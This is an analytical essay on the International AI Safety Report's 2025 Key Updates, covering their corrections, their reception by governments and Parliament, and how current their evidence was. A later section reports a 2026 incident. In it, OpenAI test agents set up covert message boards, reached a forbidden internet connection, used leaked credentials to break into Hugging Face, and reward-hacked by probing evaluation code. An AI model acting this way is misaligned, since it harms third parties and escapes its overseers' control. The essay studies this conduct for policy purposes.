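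The criticism and the repeat study were both public by July 2025, about three months before the update, but the update mentions neither. It describes the Apple study as part of a "debate" and marks it as company research, which gave readers some warning. The 2026 edition's section on current capabilities does not repeat the claim about a limit. It names narrower faults, such as lower accuracy on maths problems that contain irrelevant information, and lists problems needing "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" among the things AI could not do. Mathematical results from 2026 have since made at least the part about novel insight outdated.

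These cases give some support to the worry about lighter review. A specialist could have fixed the mistake about the 5% figure and the omission of the Apple study's critics with a sentence each. However, both affect supporting evidence, and none of the update's main conclusions depends on either.

### Corrections

It is unclear whether Bengio's team ever published a correction to either update. The 2026 edition would have been a natural place to mention one, but its opening pages list changes in AI and in the report's scope, and no errors. The only visible fix is to the disclaimer, which the second update changed without comment, leaving the October text as it was.

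METR's web page of time horizons has a dated list of changes. On 3 March 2026, METR recorded there that it had corrected the statistical mistake, and a separate post explains how much the estimates moved. The October update's best-known figure comes from this series, but the update's page has no note that METR has since recalculated it.

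## How governments, media and researchers received the updates

In their Transformer article, Bengio and colleagues write that the first update aims to give policymakers the timely evidence they need for wise decisions about AI. The two updates were widely republished and occasionally cited, but there seems to be no public record of a decision based on either. Republication and citation do not establish that policymakers used the updates, since a news agency can carry a press release that no official reads, and an author may cite an update after looking up only one fact.

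### Republication and press coverage

The Chair's office announced both updates through PR Newswire, a commercial distributor of press releases. The Australian news agency AAP carried both the October and November releases, and a Japanese press-release service run by Kyodo carried the October one. No reporter worked on these pages, although they look like news stories in a web search.

Australia's government wrote its own summaries of the updates. Its page for the first update lists three findings: AI has improved at mathematics, coding and science; it is getting better at acting autonomously; and it may be able to recognise a test and mislead the evaluators. The page does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, jobs or AI companions. The government concludes that more work is needed on governing AI. This conclusion is its own, since the updates make no recommendations. It is the closest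 thing to an official response to either update, but the government names no law, budget or deadline.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources writes in its summary of the second update that 12 companies published safety frameworks in 2025, which is slightly wrong because several of those frameworks were older. The department adds that outsiders find it difficult to verify what companies have committed to.

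The University of Maryland College of Information opens its account of the first update with growing risks in cybersecurity and biosecurity, which the Australian page leaves out. DFKI gives a balanced summary of the second update, noting that attackers can still get round safeguards and that researchers have not thoroughly studied how well many safeguards work.

All three institutions were connected to the report through a panel member or a Senior Adviser. Since publicising the findings at home is part of a panel member's job, these notices show that the outreach worked in at least two countries. They are weak evidence of interest among people outside the project.

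The updates appear to have received very little independent coverage. The first update's own lead writers and Chair wrote the most prominent article about it. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, based on an interview with him for the launch of the 2026 edition, briefly mentioned the October update as an "interim update" and left out the November one.

Wikipedia's article *International AI Safety Report* shows a similar pattern in its sources. As of March 2026, it cited press coverage of the full editions, including articles from the Guardian and Sky News, but its only source for the October update was the update itself. Wikipedia prefers independent sources, so its editors may have found none, though they may not have searched thoroughly.

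It is unclear how often researchers have cited the updates. Even a reliable count could be misleading, because the updates share a series name and many contributors with the full editions, so researchers could easily cite one document when they mean another.

### The updates in the British Parliament

The House of Lords Library, which provides research for members of the UK's upper house, made the clearest official citation in a briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI under control. The briefing states that experts agree AI systems cannot currently undermine human control, citing one page of the January 2025 edition and one of the first update, which it misdates to 5 October.

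This is a sensible use of an update, because the evidence in the 2025 edition was 13 months old by the day of the debate, and a reader could reasonably have wondered whether the judgement still held. The first update included evidence from August 2025, so the Library could show that the same team had not changed its mind.

Still, the briefing makes little use of the update. Ten of its 44 notes cite the 2025 edition, one of those ten also cites the first update, and none cites the second. For newer evidence, the Library mostly used the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK AI Security Institute published on 18 December. The Library cites that report on models hiding their abilities during tests, which the first update also covers, and on improvements in some of the skills a model would need to evade control.

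In its discussion of how to reduce the risk, the Library summarised proposals for particular laws or precautions from four organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. The Library could also have used the second update here, but the updates made no recommendations for it to summarise.

On 16 October 2025, the day after the first update came out, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned of future AI systems that might evade human oversight. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, quoted that warning in the question he put down for debate, so the debate did not arise from the update either. In the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records, none of the first eight speakers mentions the report or its updates. Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI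 for helping with his speech, Baroness Browning quoted a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, and several speakers quoted executives of AI companies.

On 10 December 2025, 15 days after the second update, Members of Parliament (MPs) debated AI safety in the House of Commons for 90 minutes. Nobody mentioned either update, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025). The second update had just reviewed the evidence on labels and watermarks for AI content, and Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, asked what the government was doing about them. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, asked whether a future law would require companies to have their most advanced models evaluated in advance. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, did not mention the report in his reply, though he later wrote a foreword to its 2026 edition.

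Two MPs cited Bengio's personal views, which the disclaimers in the updates keep separate from the text. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, quoted his warning that people would be "basically cooked" if they built smarter AI that competed with them. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru cited Bengio's support for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

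Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, also spoke in the debate. In a letter of 29 January 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), had sent her a copy of the 2025 edition, which was then the final report. There is no sign that a minister sent her either update.

### Commentary and criticism

An essay on Freakonometrics, a blog about statistics and actuarial science, interprets the format of the updates as a claim about risk. This is reasonable, because moving from yearly reports to updates within the year implies that the danger can change too much in 12 months for readers to wait. But the production schedule probably influenced the updates too, so the decision to publish one is poor evidence of how much the risk had grown.

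Neither update appears to have attracted a detailed published critique, either for exaggerating the risks or for being too timid, but the debates in Parliament show where such criticism might come from.

Some speakers thought the public discussion of AI was already too alarmist. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, said there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and cited experts who doubt that language models alone can lead to it. Most of the updates' findings are about what existing models and safeguards can do, so this objection is less serious for them than it would be for a forecast of superintelligence.

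Critics could more fairly object to the updates' use of company evidence. For example, the second update relies on figures for how well new models resist attacks that come from the models' developers, who have an interest in the results. The updates mark company sources with asterisks, but readers must still judge how far to discount them. Independent tests would address the problem better, though only the companies can provide some of this information.

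Lord Fairfax and Iqbal Mohamed spoke of a risk of human extinction and wanted governments to act at once. Readers who share that view may find the first update too cautious, because it says that laboratory evidence of deceptive behaviour has very uncertain implications for everyday use. Such caution is justified when a finding rests on a few studies, though it makes the update less useful to campaigners.

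Critics could also say that the evidence came too late, particularly in the second update, since the full edition followed only ten weeks afterwards.

Readers also took different messages from the first update. The University of Maryland used it to warn of rapidly growing risks, while the House of Lords Library used it to support a reassuring statement about the present. Both uses are compatible with the text, because AI can make people's attacks more dangerous without being able to escape human control.

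### Compared with the 2026 edition

The full edition of February 2026 received far more attention than the Key Updates. The Irish Examiner covered it for general readers in *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, and BetaKit covered it for the Canadian technology industry in *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*. The legal blog Inside Privacy summarised the findings in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The British trade association techUK discussed the report's implications for biological research in *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*.

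*AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's summary for German readers, shows that the difference in attention had little to do with new content. Among other things, it reported that developers were getting more of their improvements from post-training, that demand for entry-level workers was falling in some professions, that people could still get round technical safeguards, and that more companies had made safety commitments. Bengio and colleagues had reported versions of all four findings in October or November, but the article does not mention the updates.

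The table uses the same measures for all three documents.

| | First Key Update | Second Key Update | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release carried by AAP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australian government page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent press articles | None known | None known | At least four |
| Summaries by legal or trade bodies | None known | None known | At least two |
| Mentions in the UK Parliament | One footnote in a Library briefing | None known | A question in the Lords |
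| Forewords by ministers | None | None | Two |

Official channels treated the three documents much alike, and coverage differed only among outsiders, who could choose whether to write about them. The full edition had several advantages in attracting their interest. It dealt with more subjects, including sexual deepfakes, which BetaKit connected to a current controversy over X's AI system Grok. It was also due to inform a summit that month, according to its press release (PR Newswire, 2026), so journalists had a reason to write about it on the day it came out, while the updates had no such event.

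Coverage was not always accurate. Heise online wrote that the report "calls for" measures such as strengthening critical infrastructure, but the report makes no policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy correctly notes.

The 2026 edition also reached Parliament faster than the updates. On 3 February, the day it came out, Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that AI's capabilities were improving more quickly than anticipated, and called this a key finding. He asked whether the government would set up a group of experts to study the consequences, a recommendation he had to supply himself. The government's spokesman, Lord Leong, described the AI Security Institute's tests but did not take up the proposal (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The exchange produced no decision, so by the strictest measure of success the full edition did no better that day than the updates had.

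### Why silence proves little

Officials could have used the updates without leaving a public record. A panel member can brief a minister privately, and a civil servant can take a fact from an update without naming the source. In December 2025, for example, Narayan wrote in a parliamentary answer that many experts take loss of control seriously. He might have had in mind the first update, the AI Security Institute's work, or neither.

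The series moved from the UK government's website to its own, which may also have reduced the official record of the updates. Someone searching only government pages could easily miss them.

Nobody mentioned the updates in the December debate. This omission is more informative than omissions elsewhere because the debate covered such a similar subject. But nobody mentioned the 2025 edition either, although it had been available for more than ten months. Most backbenchers had only three minutes to speak, and the campaign group PauseAI had sent MPs a briefing for the occasion. The debate therefore suggests that the whole series had little influence on what these MPs said, but it provides almost no evidence about the updates in particular.

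Better evidence would have to come from inside governments, for example from briefing notes to ministers, panel members' reports to their ministries, or drafts of guidance with their sources attached. Surveying the officials for whom Bengio and colleagues wrote the updates would also help, especially if they were asked which decision an update had changed.

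## Whether a yearly report with updates keeps pace

A report keeps pace with AI if the findings that matter to a reader's decision haven't changed since its evidence was gathered. How recent the evidence must be therefore depends on the question. Last year's evidence may be good enough for a minister who wants to know whether AI has reduced total employment, but not for one who wants to know what the best coding agents can do.

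### How old the evidence is

Suppose that a full edition comes out every T days, and that L days pass between its evidence cutoff and its publication. Its evidence is L days old on the first day and L + T days old just before the next edition replaces it. If people read it at a steady rate in between, then

average evidence age = L + T/2

The 2025 edition covered evidence up to 55 days before its publication, and the next edition followed 370 days later. Over those 370 days, the newest evidence in the 2025 edition was on average 55 + 185 = 240 days old, or about eight months, and at most 425 days old.

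A Key Update lowers the average only for the subjects it covers, and only from the day it comes out. If it appears s days into the cycle, with a lag of l days since its own cutoff, its evidence is L + s − l days newer than the full edition's. Readers have that advantage for the remaining T − s days. If the update covers a share c of the subjects, it cuts the average over the whole cycle by

c(T − s)(L + s − l) / T

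The first Key Update came out on day 259. It gives no cutoff date but includes results from August 2025. If the cutoff was the end of that month, l was about 45 days and the cut is c × 111 × 269 / 370, or about 81c days. A cutoff a month later would raise the cut only to about 90c days, so the assumed date makes little difference.

The share c matters much more. The 2025 edition has sections on 13 kinds of risk, and the update returns to four of them. If c is therefore 4/13, the update lowered the average evidence age by 25 days, from 240 to 215. This is a harsh count because it ignores the update's material on capabilities and weights every risk equally, although the writers picked subjects with a lot of new evidence. For someone who cares only about cyberattacks, c is 1 and the average falls to 159 days.

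The same update on day 180 would have cut the average age of the evidence on its subjects by about 98 days, the most a single update with these lags could achieve. An earlier update would have had less new evidence to report, and a later one would have left readers less time to use it. Publishing it on day 180 would also have kept that evidence from getting more than 235 days old, whereas on the actual schedule it reached 314 days. The second update came out on day 300, with a lag of at most 57 days, and cut the average age for its subjects by about 56 days.

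By the same formula, Bengio's team would lower the average age of the evidence by a full day for each day cut between cutoff and publication, but by only half a day for each day cut between editions. Leaving aside any loss of scrutiny, a faster review therefore helps more per day than a faster cycle. However, the lag is only about 55 days, and some of it is unavoidable.

### How quickly the findings change

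The length of task that AI agents can complete is changing faster than any other well-measured finding. Faisal says it was doubling every 3.6 months by November 2026. The UN's scientific panel on AI gave a slower range of four to seven months in its July report, according to the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin. At these rates, a figure that is 240 days old is too low by a factor of 2 to 4.5, and one that is 159 days old is too low by a factor of 1.7 to 2.7. Neither a yearly report nor one with a late update keeps pace with this growth.

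An old figure may do less harm than it seems, because a reader who knows its date and the doubling time can estimate the current one, as long as the trend holds. It is more misleading when the change is abrupt or when nobody has measured a trend.

Most findings in the series are not numbers that double. Eight findings from the first update were compared with the 2026 edition, and two had changed because of new evidence, one on AI companions and one on models that recognise tests. The two documents' cutoffs were about three months apart. At that rate, half of the findings would have changed after about seven months. Eight findings are far too few for a reliable rate, and the writers had chosen fast-moving subjects. Still, the estimate is close to the average age of a yearly report's evidence, which is eight months, so someone reading at a random moment would find about half of the material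 on such subjects out of date.

### No Key Update in 2026

The 2025 updates can be a model for later years only if more follow. Bengio's team appears to have published none since the full edition of 3 February 2026, and no date for a third edition seems to be public. The closest thing to a commitment came at a public session about the report on 20 February, where Bengio stressed the importance of independent scientific assessments and pledged continued support for them, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

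By 5 December 2026, the full edition had been out for 305 days and its evidence was just over a year old. In the previous cycle, both updates had appeared by this point. So in practice, the series has been a yearly report with updates for only one year.

The next summit may lengthen the gap between editions. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027, and both full editions so far came out shortly before a summit. If the third edition does the same and appears at the start of June, the cycle will last 483 days, though Bengio's team could just as well publish in February again. With the 2026 edition's 64-day lag, the evidence would be about 306 days old on average over the 483-day cycle and 18 months old by the end. A longer cycle makes updates more valuable, and one in late September 2026 would have cut the average by about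 130 days.

Nobody on the team seems to have explained the silence. Bengio also co-chaired the UN's panel in 2026, which publishes its own short briefs, so he may see less need for Key Updates or have less time for them. This is a guess, but it fits the events of that summer.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether models can exploit known software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had loosened the usual safeguards to see everything the models could do, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release.

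The trouble began two months earlier, in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

- **12 May:** An agent that was supposed to work alone left a note for other agents in a shared service for installing software. Others found such notes and replied, and the service became a message board.
- **26 May:** An agent used the same service to reach the internet, which OpenAI had closed to it.
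- **4 July:** The agents' heavy use made the service crash. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed.
- **8 July:** The agents had a new message board.
- **10 July:** An agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that were exposed on the internet, and shared them.
- **11 July:** Agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, in search of answers to the benchmark.
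- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to reward hacking. During one training run, agents increasingly probed for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training reinforced this. The test also contained tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these. Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but their written reasoning suggests they expected the grader to check their method too. OpenAI's version of the grader did not, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

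The damage Hugging Face disclosed was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets. Even so, in late May one OpenAI team had seen messages between agents, and the people who handled the crash in July did not know what those messages meant. OpenAI has conceded that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions about their own systems.

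### What the series had said

The 2026 edition's evidence was 227 days old when Hugging Face disclosed the breach, but much of the background was already in the series. In their Transformer article of October 2025, Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which the best models' success rate at writing a working exploit for a real vulnerability in one attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% within the year. GPT-4.1 found seven confirmed, previously unknown flaws, and GPT-5 found 22. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and his team reported that AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions and that models were increasingly exploiting loopholes in evaluations.

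Bengio came closest to anticipating the breach, at the session on 20 February, less than five months before it happened. According to Digital Watch's summary, he named the rise of autonomous agents as a key new risk because they can run for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with each other. All of these features played a part in the breach. The UN's panel also came close. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) lists the panel's warnings of 1 July, including that science offers no guarantee that agents will follow instructions and that evidence of violations was accumulating.

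But the breach did change two findings of the first update: that AI systems had significant weaknesses in carrying out a whole attack alone, and that the evidence of models misleading their evaluators came mainly from laboratories. In July, agents broke into another company's live systems without a person directing the steps. This happened during a test with reduced safeguards, so it is weaker evidence about the products customers use.

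The second update fits the incident poorly for a different reason. It describes safeguards at three stages. The first is training, and the other two concern products and their use after release. A research model in an internal test had been through training but was never going to reach the later stages. Researchers knew about this gap. Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, a contributor to the 2026 edition, was the first author of a 2025 primer on governing AI that companies use only internally.

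A reader of the series would therefore have known that such an incident was possible, but not that one had happened. An update timed to keep the average age of the evidence low might still have missed it. Day 180 of the 2026 cycle was 2 August, and with a 45-day lag, an update that day would have covered evidence only up to 18 June, before the breach. An update on day 259, as in 2025, would have come out on 20 October with evidence up to early September. It could have covered the breach in full, although the average evidence age under the formula is higher for day 259.

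If an event is equally likely to happen on any day, and documents come out every P days with a lag of l days, the average wait until one of them covers the event is l + P/2. This has the same form as the average evidence age, and for the yearly report alone it again gives 240 days.

Other sources supplied the missing information, beginning with the two companies' own statements. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) followed the story for general readers in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter. By their 18 August issue, new details had come out and members of Congress were demanding urgent action. On 26 August, OpenAI published its full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour.

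Experts spoke to the press sooner but disagreed. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue, because it did what OpenAI asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied in effect that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Stephen Casper, who helped write the second update, said the agents did not seem well contained or well monitored. Another security researcher, Joshua Saxe, asked OpenAI for more detail so that others could assess the failure. Officials could therefore get facts and opinions within days, but nobody had yet assessed them together.

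### The UN panel's brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI produced the first document to attempt this for governments. The UN General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel publishes yearly reports, which make no policy recommendations, and thematic briefs on emerging issues. UN staff support the work, but the UN does not review or approve the findings.

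In its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised to update the text through the year and to issue briefs on developments "as they arise". It published the first brief on 21 September.

The brief covers the breach and what it implies for human control of AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio says people could lose control of an AI system when three conditions coincide: its goal is misaligned, meaning that it differs from what people intended; the system is capable enough to pursue that goal; and nothing in its surroundings prevents this. He says all three were present in a real system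 that summer.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It concludes that greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and hide what it is doing, and that stopping these agents gives no assurance that more capable ones can be stopped. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. The panel's web page for the brief adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The brief reviews practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, but makes no recommendations.

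The brief came out 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure and 26 days after the main technical reports. Scheduled updates with a 45-day lag would have to appear every 44 days to average the same 67-day delay. A team of the present size could not publish that often on every subject.

Still, the calendar seems to have influenced this document too. The panel released it in an "advance unedited version" as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Editing could presumably have finished a few weeks later, but the leaders would have left by then. The panel promises to post revised versions at the same address and to list the earlier ones, a record of changes that readers of the Key Updates don't have.

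The format also drew attention from people with no apparent part in the work. Lebanon had no seat on the International AI Safety Report's panel, but *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), from the country's National Human Rights Commission, took up the brief within two weeks. On 6 October the brief received a detailed published critique, which neither Key Update seems to have had.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise the panel's brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They ask why the panel chose this incident, and object that the brief presents a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery about models. In their view, the system did what OpenAI built it to do. They argue that harmful shortcuts followed because OpenAI set a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits. They would rather rely on corporate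 liability, which requires no agreement about catastrophic risk. They also call the panel opaque.

Some of this is fair. In its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the default interpretation, but it describes agents with goals of their own as the graver concern and gives that more space. OpenAI's account supports both explanations. A team saw the warning signs in May and nobody acted on them, which is a failure of management. The rise in cheating during training is a problem with the model itself, though OpenAI chose how to train it. Better management might have contained these agents without making the next model less inclined to cheat.

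Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language, such as the brief's statement that agents "willingly" took a risk for the good of the group. The panel states that such words are shorthand for observable behaviour, but "willingly" goes beyond describing behaviour. The updates' caution about models' written reasoning applies here. However, the critics go too far when they treat that reasoning as merely plausible text. OpenAI's monitors used it to detect the rise in unauthorised communication, so it does contain information about what the agents were doing.

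The panel describes civil liability as an established way to make those responsible bear some of the cost, and lists the difficulties of proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. This account is cautious, and a lawyer with more time might have written a more helpful one.

Two days after the release, Bengio told the UN Security Council that agents had taken actions that would be crimes if a human had committed them, and that the companies offered no convincing technical solutions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He called the threat unprecedented and urged the Council to act. He is entitled to that opinion, but it is much stronger than anything in the brief, which neither predicts a severe loss of control nor recommends a policy. Because the speech came so soon after the brief, many listeners will treat them as one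 message.

### The case for the present rhythm

The best reason to leave the series as it is may be that governments move more slowly than the report. A law can take years to pass and has to work for even longer, so it should rest on findings that last. Most of the updates' findings still held when the next full edition came out. The general warnings about agents in early 2026 would also have justified stricter rules for internal tests, even if no one had known about Hugging Face.

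Officials also have little time to read. At two minutes a page, the 2026 edition takes more than seven hours. The second update's 13 pages of highlights and main text take less than half an hour, but an official has to notice that it exists and work out which parts of the full edition it replaces. Even specialists still use old editions. A brief on AI deception hosted by the United Nations University lists the January 2025 edition as a resource, along with a paper dated 27 November 2025. By then the edition's evidence was almost a year old and both Key Updates were out. Publishing more updates would not have helped readers who missed those two.

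This is a good argument against very frequent updates, but a weaker one for publishing none, as happened in 2026. Some decisions also take much less than years. After the breach, OpenAI tightened its controls within weeks, and members of Congress wanted answers in August. People who have to act that quickly will use whatever information is available, and a company's own account usually comes out first.

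### The case for more frequent updates

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl issued updates because of the pace of AI, which is also the main argument for a faster series. If that was a good reason when task lengths doubled every four months, it is at least as good when they double every 3.6 months. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns on its page for the July report that clear evidence may come too late to act on, a version of the 2026 edition's evidence dilemma.

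The table shows what more frequent reporting would achieve, assuming a 370-day cycle, evenly spaced documents that each cover every subject, and 13 pages of main text per update.

| Updates between full editions | Average evidence age, 50-day lag | Average evidence age, 25-day lag | Extra pages to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 235 days | 210 days | 0 |
| 1 | 143 days | 118 days | 13 |
| 3 | 96 days | 71 days | 39 |
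| 11 | 65 days | 40 days | 143 |

The first update makes by far the largest difference. Going from three updates to 11 saves another 31 days, but adds 104 pages for each reader and eight more rounds of drafting and comments. Halving the lag saves almost as many days without adding pages. The table also overstates the benefit of frequent updates, because a 13-page update cannot cover every subject in the full edition.

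Monthly updates on the labour market would mostly repeat that little had changed, and could give a small study too much prominence just because it was new. Frequent updates suit measurements better. Bengio's team could keep a few important figures current on a web page, as METR does with its time horizons. The updates could then concentrate on findings that need interpretation. This would take a small amount of steady work, and someone would have to decide when a new measurement is reliable enough to include.

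### The case for briefs after events

A brief published after an event answers a question that officials are already asking. In September 2026, they wanted to know what the breach meant, and the UN's panel could focus entirely on that. Average evidence age is a poor measure of such a brief because it gives no extra weight to the time and subject for which people most need the brief. By the formula, a brief on one of 13 risks, published on the same date with the same 26-day lag, would lower the average for the whole series by only about eight days.

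The drawback is that events then set the agenda. A series published only after incidents would cover a break-in, which has a date and makes headlines, but might never cover emotional dependence on AI companions or a slow fall in hiring of young translators. The critics' complaint about the choice of case is relevant here, even for readers who reject their other arguments. A full edition would have covered the breach alongside a dozen other risks, giving readers some sense of proportion.

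Briefs also depend on disclosure. The UN's panel could write about the Hugging Face incident because two companies disclosed it and METR was able to investigate. Even a serious incident would not prompt a brief if the company kept it to itself. A scheduled report partly remedies this, because preparing it involves looking for evidence on every subject, whether or not there is news.

It is also unclear what should count as an event. The panel does not seem to have published a rule for this, and neither does Bengio's team for the Key Updates. A modest rule would be enough, such as a promise to publish within 60 days of any incident in which an AI system causes harm outside the company that runs it. The panel could still use its judgement about other developments, and outsiders could tell when it had missed an incident the rule covered.

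The two formats can support each other, and the UN's panel already combines them. Its next yearly report is due to inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, a month before the summit in Geneva. If the International AI Safety Report also publishes a third edition for Geneva, governments will receive two broad reviews of the same evidence within weeks. Because Bengio leads or co-leads both groups, agreement between the reviews would be less reassuring than it looked. Alternatively, the UN's panel could cover incidents while the International AI Safety Report updates its detailed chapters, especially on safeguards, where it has experienced writers and a brief of a few pages can do little. The panel's members would then have to be willing to respond quickly to each incident, and they have done so only once.
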